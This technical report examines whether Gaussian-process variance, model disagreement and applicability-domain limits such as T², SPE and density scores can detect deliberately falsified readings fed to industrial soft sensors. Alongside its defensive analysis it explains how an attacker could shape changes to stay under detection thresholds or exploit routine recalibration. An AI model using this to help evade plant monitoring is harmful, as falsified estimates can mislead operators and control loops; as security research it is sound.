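# Can predictive uncertainty and applicability-domain checks reveal manipulated soft sensor inputs?

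## What is a soft sensor, and what counts as a manipulated input?

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity in an industrial process from readings that are easy to take. Product purity is a typical example, because measuring it usually takes a laboratory, while thermometers, pressure gauges and flow meters give readings continuously. The main users are refineries, steel plants, polymer plants and cement works, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a survey by Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024). Some soft sensors encode physical laws, but most recent research concerns data-driven ones, which engineers fit to historical records. This report covers the data-driven kind.

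Plants act on these estimates, so someone who falsifies the readings can cause wrong decisions without touching the product. Three checks might reveal the tampering. The first is the variance that a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, attaches to each estimate. The second is disagreement among several models given the same readings. The third is whether the readings fall outside the limits engineers set on the applicability domain, the region of input space in which they consider the estimates reliable. All three were designed to detect unintentional problems, and whether they also detect tampering is an open question.

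### One column in a refinery

Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, worked with a depropanizer at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. This is a distillation column that separates hydrocarbons with three carbon atoms from those with four or five. The quantity of interest is the main impurity in the product that leaves at the bottom. Eleven inputs are available: the flow of feed, the flow of reflux (condensed liquid returned to the column), the heat supplied at the base, two pressures, four temperatures, and two ratios computed from these. Their values at one moment form the input vector. The soft sensor turns that vector into a single number, the estimate. The refinery's existing soft sensor needs only three of the eleven:

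impurity = a₀ + a₁ × (bottom pressure) + a₂ × (temperature at column bottom) + a₃ × (heat ÷ feed flow)

Engineers choose the four coefficients so that the formula reproduces laboratory measurements, which are scarce. In more than two years of production, the refinery recorded 32,061 input vectors and 181 laboratory values, or one laboratory value for every 177 vectors, with at least four days between them on average. When a laboratory value differs significantly from the estimate, standard practice is to shift the constant a₀ to close the gap. In a simulation on the later half of the data, the refinery's formula needed this shift at 28.4 percent of the laboratory values. Mismatches are so common that one more would hardly make anyone suspect tampering. The shift could even help an attacker. If a steady manipulation raised the estimate, the correction at the next laboratory value would lower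 a₀, and the formula's estimates would be too low once the manipulation stopped.

Other plants check more often. Lawrence and colleagues say that quality is usually sampled once per eight-hour shift or once per day. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) uses data from a debutanizer, a column that removes butane from gasoline. The column's sensors report every 6 minutes, but the butane measurement takes 45 minutes, so even there the laboratory value arrives eight samples late.

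In the meantime, people and machines act on the estimate. Lawrence and colleagues explain that once a soft sensor has given reasonable results online, it serves as the measuring device in a control loop, and the panel operator takes over the application. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds that a wrong estimate can also disturb alarms and production scheduling, and that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining take hours or days. When estimates go bad, engineers check the input data first. The survey lists sensor failures, transmission problems, outliers, shutdowns and plant upsets as the problems they look for, but it does not list deliberate manipulation.

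### Four causes of a strange input

An input vector may differ from the ones engineers used to fit the model because the plant has entered a new operating condition, for instance after a change in demand or raw material prices. Every reading is then true, but the model is being used outside the conditions it was fitted to. Late in the depropanizer record, the operating conditions seem to change considerably, and all the newly designed soft sensors depart from the laboratory values, while the refinery's old three-input formula still performs well.

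Slow drift is harder to detect because each input vector may look normal compared with the one before it. Instruments lose their calibration, the feedstock varies, and equipment ages, so the estimate moves away from the true value over weeks.

A sensor fault usually begins when one instrument sticks, lags or breaks. In *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses*, Brunner, Siegl and colleagues (2021) describe the common remedy, which is to predict each reading from the others and treat a large gap between the predicted and actual values as a symptom of a fault. They still rank tolerance to sensor faults as the greatest challenge in soft sensor development, at least for fermentation and similar processes. One reason is that a distorted reading can look normal and raise no alarm, as Zong, Jia and He (2026) note in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy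 Industrial Process Inference*.

The remaining cause is manipulation. A manipulated input is an input vector in which someone has deliberately changed one or more readings. If x is the unaltered vector, δ the change and f the soft sensor, then the soft sensor receives x + δ, and the bias is the resulting shift in its estimate, f(x + δ) − f(x). For the refinery's formula, the bias is a₁ times the change in pressure, plus a₂ times the change in temperature, plus a₃ times the change in the heat ratio. Falsifying laboratory values or training records is also sabotage, but it falls outside this definition because it leaves the input vector unaltered. An operator actually opening a valve falls outside it too, because the readings then reflect what happened.

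A failing thermometer's errors do not depend on the soft sensor's coefficients, whereas a person can choose the readings that move the estimate most, alter several together, and decide how much and when to change them. Zong, Jia and He based their correction method on the observation that a real operating change tends to shift many variables at once, so the method holds back from correcting readings when many conflict simultaneously. This is sensible for faults, but it also helps hide manipulation by anyone who can alter enough readings.

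One alarm may respond to all four causes because it depends only on the input values. A thermometer that reads three degrees high through wear produces the same input vector as one that reads three degrees high through tampering, and so the same score on any check computed from that vector. Results from Mojto and colleagues show how far unmanipulated data alone can push such a score. On a second refinery unit, which hydrotreats gasoil, they applied Hotelling's T², the squared distance of an input from the training mean, scaled by the training covariance. They set the limit to accept 99.7 percent of the data. About 29,900 points remained after they removed shutdowns, so roughly 90 should have failed, but 13,874 did, nearly half. They attribute this to the unit's several distinct steady states, which distort a statistic built around a single centre. They were cleaning historical data, but a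 live alarm with the same limit would have had the same problem.

### Published attacks on soft sensors

Research on deliberate attacks has focused on neural-network soft sensors. Kong and Ge (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors*, were the first to test existing attack methods on them. They found shortcomings and designed two algorithms that target the output directly, aiming for false estimates that are harder to notice and more likely to lead technicians into wrong operations. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, report that in experiments on ammonia synthesis, the false estimates could have prompted staff to cut the material input or lower the reaction temperature unnecessarily. Chen, Zhu and He (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors*, introduced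 the mirror output attack and a translated version of it. The names suggest that the target is a mirror image of the unmanipulated estimate, shifted in the second case. The knowledge-guided attack, from Guo's group, steers the estimate using a second soft sensor built from process knowledge, so the attacker doesn't need laboratory values. Attackers who lack the real model have to prepare their changes on a substitute. Guo and colleagues report that these changes work very well on the substitute, but that on the real soft sensor the false estimates are less plausible and fluctuate more, which makes them easier to detect.

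The harm from small input changes varies greatly between systems. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors*, ran four attacks against a soft sensor for the thermal deformation of a rotor, and they note that existing detectors generally miss small perturbations. Under those small perturbations, the unprotected model's mean absolute error was 8 to 36 percent higher than on normal inputs, depending on the attack. That increase is modest, but an average over many inputs doesn't show how much harm one well-timed change could do. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) found a far larger effect in an engine, with changes of at most 1 percent in one sensor's readings and 0.1 percent in another's, in line with the noise observed in those sensors. The mean relative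 error of the estimated fuel quantity rose from 6.61 to 43.88 percent. Training on noisy examples helped only a little, with an error of 33.38 percent under attack.

Lawrence and colleagues sorted 534 publications by the evidence behind them and found 13 that reported actual industrial use. Of these, four used support vector machines, three used partial least squares (a linear method) and two used Gaussian processes. None used deep neural networks, the kind of model that these attacks target, although they appear in 87 of the 534 publications. Plants do not publish everything they install, so actual use is surely higher than these counts. Guo and colleagues, in the 2024 work, blame the threat of attack for the slow adoption of deep models. The survey instead lists difficulties such as too few laboratory values, changing operating conditions, and maintenance.

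### How to score a check

Each check gives an input vector a score, which is higher when the input is more unusual or the estimate is less certain. The check raises a warning when the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers usually set from clean data. For example, Zong, Jia and He start correcting a reading only when its conflict with the other sensors is larger than 95 percent of the conflicts in a clean calibration set.

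The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that exceed the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. With a new input vector every 6 minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 2.4 false alarms a day. Some designers therefore first choose a tolerable time between false alarms, then derive the threshold from it. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) does this with a target of one hour, though few control rooms would tolerate such frequent false alarms for long.

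Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single figure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

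AUROC can make a check look more useful than it is. Suppose clean and manipulated scores follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.90. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the check catches only about 30 percent of the manipulated inputs. The AUROC is much higher because it includes performance at false-alarm rates that no plant would accept.

### Why uncertainty might rise, and why it might not

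Uncertainty about an estimate has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process or the measurement, and more data would not reduce it. The depropanizer's feed is a mixture of nine hydrocarbons whose proportions cannot be determined from the plant readings, so the same eleven input values can occur with different impurity levels. Laboratory error adds to the scatter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. It should be large for an operating condition the column had never entered when engineers fitted the model.

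A probabilistic model's predictive variance, the spread it assigns to its output, contains both:

predictive variance = average noise variance + variance among the estimates of all models that fit the training data plausibly

The noise term is the aleatoric part and the variance among models is the epistemic part. Only the epistemic part is closely related to how unfamiliar an input is, and noise can hide changes in it. If the noise variance is 1.0 and the epistemic part triples from 0.05 to 0.15, the total variance rises by less than 10 percent.

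All three checks rest on the hope that altered readings will form a combination the plant has seldom or never produced. Few training data lie near such a combination, so the distance from familiar data, the epistemic uncertainty or the disagreement among models should exceed the threshold.

A check can miss a manipulated input that looks familiar. In the extreme case, the altered vector equals one that the column produced last month without manipulation, so any check that examines only the current vector must return last month's score. A check-unaware manipulation, designed without regard to the check, might produce a familiar input by luck, whereas a check-aware manipulation is designed to produce one that biases the estimate while keeping the score below the threshold.

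Uncertainty checks can also miss a manipulated input because the model is overconfident. The input is unusual, but the variance stays small or the models agree on the same wrong value. Guo and colleagues write that deep networks under attack produce errors "with high confidence", but an ordinary regression network outputs a number with no measure of confidence. Only an experiment could show whether an added variance estimate would have risen. A better model or a better measure of uncertainty could correct overconfidence, but if a manipulated input exactly matches genuine data, detecting it requires information from outside the input vector, such as its recent history, an independent instrument or the next laboratory value.

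## How does an applicability-domain limit decide that an input is unfamiliar?

An applicability-domain check scores an input vector by its distance from the training inputs or by the density of training inputs around it. Because the score does not depend on the model's estimate, the check works with any type of model and can flag strange readings even when the estimate seems ordinary. However, it does not measure how wrong the estimate is. Engineers who rely on it assume that models make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data.

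### From molecules to distillation columns

The idea of an applicability domain comes from chemistry. Toxicologists use quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), models that predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. A regulator who receives such a prediction needs to know whether the model suits that kind of chemical. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) therefore requires "a defined domain of applicability" in its principles for validating these models. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) explains how to meet this requirement, which is still on the OECD's checklist for assessing such models (OECD, 2023).

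In the guidance's example, chemists fit a line relating the narcotic effect of alcohols to their molecular weight, using ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of two training chemicals. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain, even though they are also alcohols.

The OECD warns that no sharp boundary separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones. A narrow domain excludes many chemicals the model could have handled, while a wide one admits more bad predictions. A chemical can also have familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination. For example, simple carbon chains, the same chains with a halogen atom added, and ordinary esters all act on fish in the same way, but an ester with a halogen next to its carbonyl group is drastically more toxic. Plant readings can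 likewise each be normal but form an abnormal combination.

Kimito Funatsu's laboratory at the University of Tokyo did much to bring the applicability domain to soft sensors. *Classification Model Based Approach to Definition of Applicability Domain of QSPR model* (Migita, Arakawa and Funatsu) compared two ways of defining the domain of a model for solubility in water. *Relationships between applicability domain and accuracy of prediction of regression models* (Kaneko, Arakawa and Funatsu, 2009) then applied the same distance measures to chemical properties and to soft sensors. Funatsu (2016) calls the soft sensor a "chemoinformatic model" in his lecture slides, *Soft Sensor*, and lists the applicability domain among the problems of building one.

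Not every applicability-domain method from chemistry carried over to soft sensors. A chemist can examine a molecule for a fragment that no training chemical contains. But a plant produces a new input vector every few minutes, and the vector contains only numbers, so soft sensor engineers depend on the numerical methods.

### Ranges and leverage

The simplest limit is the range of each input. Engineers record the lowest and highest training value of every reading, and the check raises a warning when a new reading is outside its range. The OECD guidance notes that the box formed by these ranges may contain large empty regions and that the method ignores correlation between inputs. A tighter alternative is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. It excludes the empty corners of the box but still includes any gaps in the middle of the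 data, and it is slow to compute when there are many inputs.

Leverage measures how far a sample is from the training mean, allowing for how the input variables vary together. Training samples have leverages between 0 and 1, with an average of p/n, where n is the number of training samples and p is the number of input variables plus one. The usual warning limit is 3p/n, three times the average.

One example in the guidance is a model that predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, from a single input. Its training set has 86 chemicals, so the limit is 3 × 2 ÷ 86, or 0.07. Two of the eight new test chemicals exceed this limit, but so do six of the training chemicals (7 percent), even though the training data define what is familiar.

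### T² and correlated readings

Process engineers more often use T², which is leverage on a different scale. If m is the training mean and S the training covariance, then

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

leverage = 1/n + T²/(n − 1)

For a soft sensor with three inputs and 181 training samples, the number of laboratory values in the depropanizer record, the warning leverage is 0.066, which corresponds to a T² of 10.9. If the readings are assumed to be normally distributed, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives a T² limit of 11.3, so the chemists' rule of thumb and the statistical method give nearly the same limit.

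An example with two inputs shows what T² adds to range limits. Imagine thermometers on neighbouring trays of a column, whose readings have a correlation of 0.9. After standardising, each reading has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the formula becomes

T² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) ÷ 0.19

At the point (1, 1), both thermometers read one standard deviation high. At (1, −1), one reads high and the other low. Both points are at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean, and both fall within range limits of ±3. But T² is 0.2 ÷ 0.19, or about 1.05, for the first point and 3.8 ÷ 0.19, or 20, for the second. The 99 percent limit for two normally distributed inputs is 9.21, so T² passes the first point and flags the second. Neighbouring trays warm and cool together, so the column almost never produces a reading of +1 beside one of −1.

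### SPE and the directions that T² leaves out

With dozens of correlated inputs, some combinations of readings barely vary in the training data. T² divides by those tiny variances, so ordinary measurement noise can produce huge scores. Engineers avoid this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training data vary most. They keep the first few directions and calculate T² only within them. The squared prediction error (SPE) covers the remaining directions by measuring the squared distance from the input vector to the subspace formed by the retained ones.

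For the two thermometers, the main direction, in which both readings rise together, accounts for 95 percent of the variance. The other direction, in which one rises while the other falls, has a variance of only 0.1. If the engineer keeps just the main direction, the 99 percent limits are 6.63 for T² and 0.66 for SPE.

| Input | Range limits of ±3 | T² in both directions (limit 9.21) | T² in main direction only (limit 6.63) | SPE (limit 0.66) |
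|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | pass | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | pass | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | pass | 6.58 | 6.58 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | warning | 26.3 | 26.3 | 0 |

After PCA, T² alone misses (1, −1), and SPE alone misses (5, 5) because that point is extreme but keeps the usual relation between the readings. Engineers therefore need both. The point (2.5, 2.5) passes every check in the table, so someone who raised both readings together from the mean to that point would trigger no warning. The bias this could produce depends on the soft sensor's coefficients and is calculated in a later section.

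*Soft Sensors and Its Applications* (Liu and Chen, 2013), a set of lecture slides, describes a plant procedure in which the soft sensor gives an estimate only if T² and SPE are both below their limits. Otherwise, the engineer can mark the suspect readings as missing and calculate the estimate from the others, or switch the soft sensor off until someone has fixed the problem.

An example in the slides also shows why broken correlations are dangerous. Five inputs always move together, but the quantity of interest depends only on the second. This can't be learned from historical data, because a formula that uses only the first input fits as well as one that gives all five a weight of 0.2. Both formulas predict well while the inputs keep moving together. But if someone raises only the first reading by one unit, the first formula's estimate rises by 1 and the second's by 0.2, although the true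 quantity has not changed. SPE suits this case well, because changing one reading alone breaks the correlation.

T² and SPE both describe the training data as a single cloud around one centre, which is why T² rejected so much of the hydrotreater's data. They can also accept unfamiliar inputs. If a plant alternates between two steady states, the mean lies between them, perhaps where the plant has never run. An input from that region has a T² close to zero, and its SPE is also close to zero if the line joining the two states is one of the retained directions.

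### Neighbours, density and one-class boundaries

Other methods compare an input with individual training points instead of a single centre. *Evaluation and Optimization Methods for Applicability Domain Methods and Their Hyperparameters* (Kaneko, 2024) defines three of them. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from the new input to the k closest training inputs. A typical k is 5 or 10, though no value is best in general.

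In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) show one way to set the limit. For every training chemical, they calculate the average distance to its three nearest neighbours, then take the mean and standard deviation of these averages. A new chemical is outside the domain if its own average distance is more than about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, which is the cutoff for the top 5 percent of a normal distribution.

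A score based on distance to the nearest neighbours can miss a change in one reading when there are many inputs. With eleven inputs, for example, ordinary scatter in ten of them already puts some distance between any vector and its neighbours, so a moderate change in the eleventh may add little. A single limit also works poorly when a plant's data are unevenly spread. Vectors from a rarely used operating mode have distant neighbours and cause false alarms, while in a dense region an attacker can change a vector considerably before it reaches the limit. The local outlier factor reduces this second problem by comparing the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours.

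Density methods estimate how common each region of input space is. In kernel density estimation, every training point contributes a small bump, and the density at a new input is the average height of all the bumps there. The engineer chooses a minimum density, such as the level that 99 percent of clean inputs exceed, and any input below it counts as unfamiliar. Unlike T², this method can find empty regions inside the data and follow curved boundaries. According to the OECD, it is also more restrictive, so fewer inputs count as familiar. Bumps that are too narrow leave genuine inputs outside the limit, while bumps that are too wide fill in the gaps that the method should detect. With many inputs, the training data become too sparse to determine the right width.

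The one-class support vector machine draws the boundary directly. In Kaneko's version the score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − b

where the xᵢ are training inputs, and the training procedure sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. This is again a sum of bumps, of a width that depends on γ, and an input is outside when f is negative. A setting called ν controls roughly what fraction of the training data ends up outside. Kaneko has a rule for choosing γ from the data but none for ν, so someone has to decide how much of the plant's own history to treat as abnormal.

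All these methods depend on clean training data. If a sensor fault went unnoticed for a month and the readings stayed in the training data, the check treats that fault as familiar. If an attacker reproduced the fault, the manipulated inputs would fall inside the domain. In *Applicability Domain in Classification and Regression Analyses*, Kaneko and Funatsu also consider domains based on the spread among several models, which belong under ensemble disagreement.

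### Does error grow with distance?

Researchers have tested the link between distance and error many times, but always on real molecules, real materials and the ordinary history of real plants. Nobody in the studies below altered a reading to shift an estimate. This matters because average error can rise steadily with distance while a few inputs close to the training data still have large errors, and an attacker would look for those inputs. A model can also be accurate at a forged vector and still mislead the operator, because its estimate is right for a column with those readings and the actual column has different ones.

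Hosni and colleagues predicted how strongly compounds act on the enzyme COX-2, first for randomly chosen test compounds and then for compounds from structural clusters that were absent from the training data. In one illustrative pair of tests, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.74 for the random compounds to 0.93 for the unfamiliar clusters. The model also gave intervals meant to contain 68 percent of the measured values. The average interval width grew from 1.35 to 1.49, but not by enough, since the intervals contained 69 percent of the values for the random compounds and only 61 percent for the unfamiliar clusters. Across many other data sets, the nearest-neighbour limit usually separated compounds with more reliable uncertainty estimates from those with less reliable ones.

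Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that kernel density was an effective measure of the domain across several model types and sets of materials data. Kaneko developed a method for choosing a measure for a given model. It first predicts each sample with a model that was not trained on it. For each measure, it then sorts the samples from most to least familiar and plots the error as it includes more of them. If the model is more accurate on familiar samples, the curve starts low and rises. The method selects the measure with the smallest area under this curve.

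Kaneko compared 110 combinations of measure and setting on eight data sets. The nearest-neighbour score performed best on all four sets of molecules, with k ranging from 3 to 30. The local outlier factor performed best on superconductors, and the one-class support vector machine on thermoelectric materials and two sets of tablet spectra. Because no measure was best everywhere, a plant cannot just copy another plant's choice. Kaneko selected the best combinations and plotted their curves on the same samples, which makes them look somewhat better than they would on new data. A setting that ranks samples well may also fail to give a usable limit. For one set of spectra, the support vector machine's best ν was 0.43, which would leave about 43 percent of the training data outside the boundary.

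*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) is the broadest comparison, covering eight techniques, seven regression models and five data sets. The most accurate technique was a new one based on a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random rather than fixed, so its output varies from run to run. The researchers who ran the benchmark also designed this technique, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the result suggests that a model's own uncertainty contains useful information that distance from the training data does not.

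Fewer studies have tested applicability-domain limits on soft sensors. Kaneko and colleagues (2009) measured an input's distance to the training mean and to the nearest training sample. Linking these distances to past errors improved error estimates for chemical properties and, for soft sensors, detected faults better than a traditional method.

*Development of a model selection method* (Okada, Kaneko and Funatsu, 2012) gives detailed figures for a distillation column at Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima works, where a soft sensor estimates a concentration in the bottom product from 19 inputs. The researchers had two versions of the soft sensor. One predicted changes in the concentration and never needed refitting, while the other was continually refitted to the latest data. They counted a moment as abnormal when the errors of the two versions differed by more than 0.3. They used records from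 2002 and 2003 to train checks to recognise such moments, then tested the checks on records from 2004 to 2006.

A support vector machine using the readings detected 47.7 percent of the abnormal moments. Applying PCA to the readings first raised this to 55.9 percent, and a related transformation raised it to 58.0 percent. These checks still missed over 40 percent, even though they learned from labelled examples of normal and abnormal moments, an advantage that an ordinary domain limit lacks. The best result, 77.3 percent, came from the spread among several estimates for the same moment, an index that Kaneko and Funatsu (2011) had introduced in *Improvement and Estimation of Prediction Accuracy of Soft Sensor Models*.

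The spread check classified 94.2 percent of all moments correctly and flagged 3,210 of 39,515. If these figures come from the same test record, as they appear to, only about 4.3 percent of the moments were abnormal and roughly three in five warnings were false. A check that never gave a warning would then have been more accurate, at 95.7 percent.

Kaneko and Funatsu (2013), in *Applicability domain of soft sensor models based on one‐class support vector machine*, used the density score to judge whether the soft sensor or the analyser that measures the product is wrong when the two disagree. They predicted from the score how large the soft sensor's error should be for each input. A large disagreement in a sparse region probably means that the plant has changed and the model no longer fits. In a dense region the soft sensor should be accurate, so a large disagreement points to a faulty analyser.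 On industrial data their density score did better than the traditional distances. However, this reasoning could mislead staff if the readings have been manipulated. A forged vector in a dense region has a small expected error, so when the analyser contradicts the estimate, staff would suspect the analyser even though its value is correct.

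## What does Gaussian-process variance measure?

Gaussian-process regression gives a variance with every estimate, so engineers who build a soft sensor with it get a warning score without designing a separate domain limit. Once the model's settings are fixed, the variance depends only on where the input lies relative to the training inputs. It is therefore closer to the distance measures in the previous section than to a measure of how wrong the estimate might be.

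### From a kernel to an estimate and a variance

Ordinary regression picks one type of function, such as the refinery's three-input formula, and fits its coefficients. Gaussian-process regression starts from a probability distribution over many possible functions and updates it with the data. *Regression*, a chapter of the standard textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. For a soft sensor, each random variable is the unknown function's value at one possible input vector.

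The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² ÷ 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The signal variance s² sets how far the function typically deviates from its average. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance an input must move before the function can change much. Two inputs much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same function value, and the value at one input gives almost no information about the value several length scales away.

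Suppose engineers have n training input vectors, each with a laboratory value that equals the true function value plus noise of variance σ². They subtract the average from the laboratory values, so the function's expected value before seeing data is zero. For a new input x*, the results are

estimate = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

where y is the column of n laboratory values, K is the n × n table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k* is the column of kernel values between the new input and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The estimate is a weighted sum of the laboratory values. The variance starts at k(x*, x*), which is s² for this kernel, and the second term subtracts what the training data reveal. Far from all the training inputs k* is nearly zero, so the variance stays near s².

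Gaussian-process variance measures uncertainty about the underlying function, so it is epistemic. To get the variance of a new laboratory measurement, engineers add the noise variance σ². In the basic method σ² is the same for every input, so adding it doesn't change which inputs trigger warnings if engineers raise the threshold by the same amount. Adding it can change the warnings in models whose noise varies from input to input.

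Engineers usually choose s², ℓ and σ² to maximise the log marginal likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the laboratory values:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards a good fit, the second penalises complexity, and the third is constant.

### Why plants use it

Gaussian processes suit soft sensors because they work well with few laboratory values. The exact method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples, which is prohibitive for a million samples but trivial for the depropanizer's 181. In *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements*, Espinel-Ríos and Duan (2026) used Gaussian processes to estimate glucose concentration from electrical currents, because the method can follow nonlinear relationships, allows for measurement noise and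 quantifies uncertainty.

Lawrence and colleagues' survey showed that Gaussian processes have also been used in real plants. Abusnina's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Gaussian Process Adaptive Soft Sensors and their Applications in Inferential Control Systems*, was supervised partly at the chemical company Evonik. Abusnina connected a Gaussian-process soft sensor to a controller in simulation, and combined the Gaussian process with a nonlinear form of PCA to keep the control system reliable during faults.

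### The laboratory values drop out of the variance

Rasmussen and Williams point out that the laboratory values y appear in the formula for the estimate but not the one for the variance. If someone replaced every laboratory value with a random number and kept the same kernel settings, the estimates would become useless but every variance would stay the same. Laboratory values influence the variance only through the choice of s², ℓ and σ².

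The smallest possible example has one reading and one training input, at 0. With a signal variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula becomes

variance = 1 − exp(−x²) ÷ 1.01

| Reading x | Variance | Estimate if the laboratory value at 0 was 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

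The variance can reach 1, but changing the reading from 0 to 0.1 raises it only from 0.010 to 0.020. That would trigger a warning only if the threshold lay between those two values. Clean inputs rarely coincide with a training input. If they are often as much as half a length scale away, the threshold has to be above 0.23 to avoid constant false alarms, and a shift of 0.1 goes unnoticed. Moving the reading to 2 would almost certainly trigger a warning.

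Adding a second training input at 1 shows that a large bias can come with a small variance. If both laboratory values are 0, moving the reading from 0 to 0.5 raises the variance from 0.010 to 0.036 and leaves the estimate at 0. If the laboratory values are 0 and 2, the variances are the same, but the estimate moves from 0.02 to 1.09. That bias of 1.07 is more than five times the model's standard deviation at 0.5, which is 0.19.

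The variance covers only the part of the function that the model has not learned, so it misses the bias, which comes from the learned part. Here the model has learned that the quantity rises between 0 and 1, so an attacker who raises the reading gets a higher estimate that the training data support. More laboratory values between 0 and 1 would shrink the variance further but leave the bias about the same.

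### The same formula as leverage

For a linear model the connection with the previous section is exact. In Bayesian linear regression, the estimate is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights have a Gaussian prior distribution with covariance Σ. This is a Gaussian process with the kernel xᵀΣx′. Its variance is

variance = x*ᵀ A⁻¹ x*, with A = XXᵀ ÷ σ² + Σ⁻¹

where the columns of X are the training inputs, each with an extra entry of 1 for the constant term. If the prior is very broad, Σ⁻¹ is negligible and the variance becomes σ² x*ᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹x*. This is the noise variance multiplied by the leverage, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.

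With the previous section's three inputs and 181 samples, the average training leverage is 0.022 and the warning limit is 0.066. With noise included, the variance of a predicted measurement is 1.022σ² at the average leverage and 1.066σ² at the limit. The error bar on an operator's screen would therefore be only about 2 percent wider at the warning limit than at a typical training input. A person watching the error bars would miss this difference, but an automatic check on the epistemic part of the variance could detect the increase.

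With a squared-exponential kernel, unlike in the linear model, the variance can't exceed s², so it barely distinguishes an input three length scales from the data from one thirty away. The variance can also rise in gaps inside the data, which T² misses. For example, with steady states at −3 and 3 and a length scale of 1, the variance midway between them is above 0.99s².

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) showed how much of the variance simply reflects distance from the training data. They fitted models to chemical measurements of white wine, then used each model's epistemic uncertainty to separate red wines from held-out white wines. The Gaussian process and Bayesian linear regression both reached an AUROC of 0.979. Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of T² and can be computed without a model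 of wine quality, reached 0.982.

The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The AUROC fell to 0.566 for the Gaussian process and 0.485 for Bayesian linear regression, both close to chance. A classifier given examples of both kinds of wine could still separate them, with an AUROC of 0.954. The test used wine data that nobody had manipulated, not data from an industrial process. Still, someone who forged readings at an ordinary distance from the training data would exploit the same weakness.

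### What the kernel settings change

The kernel divides every distance by the length scale, so the same manipulation can produce very different variances. With one training input at 0 and the same signal and noise variances as before, the figures are:

| Reading | ℓ = 0.3 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

A short length scale would make the check more sensitive, but it would also give clean inputs high variances and make the estimates poor between training points. *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide, warns that a model with this kernel generally can't extrapolate more than one length scale from its data.

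A wrong length scale also distorts how the model divides variation in the data between signal and noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 3, the best-fitting noise standard deviation rose to 0.89 because the model treated real variation as noise. With a length scale of 0.3, it fell to 0.00005, and the fitted curve bent sharply to follow chance differences between points. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct settings.

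The shape of the kernel matters most for small changes. The squared-exponential kernel assumes an extremely smooth function, while Matérn kernels allow rougher ones. At a reading of 0.1 in the one-point example, the variance is 0.020 for the squared exponential, 0.036 for a common Matérn kernel and 0.19 for the roughest Matérn kernel. Abusnina compared five kernels for soft sensors and found that Matérn kernels generally gave more accurate estimates than the squared exponential, especially on clean, well-prepared data. That comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that rougher kernels would catch more manipulation, and these kernels also raise the variance of clean inputs.

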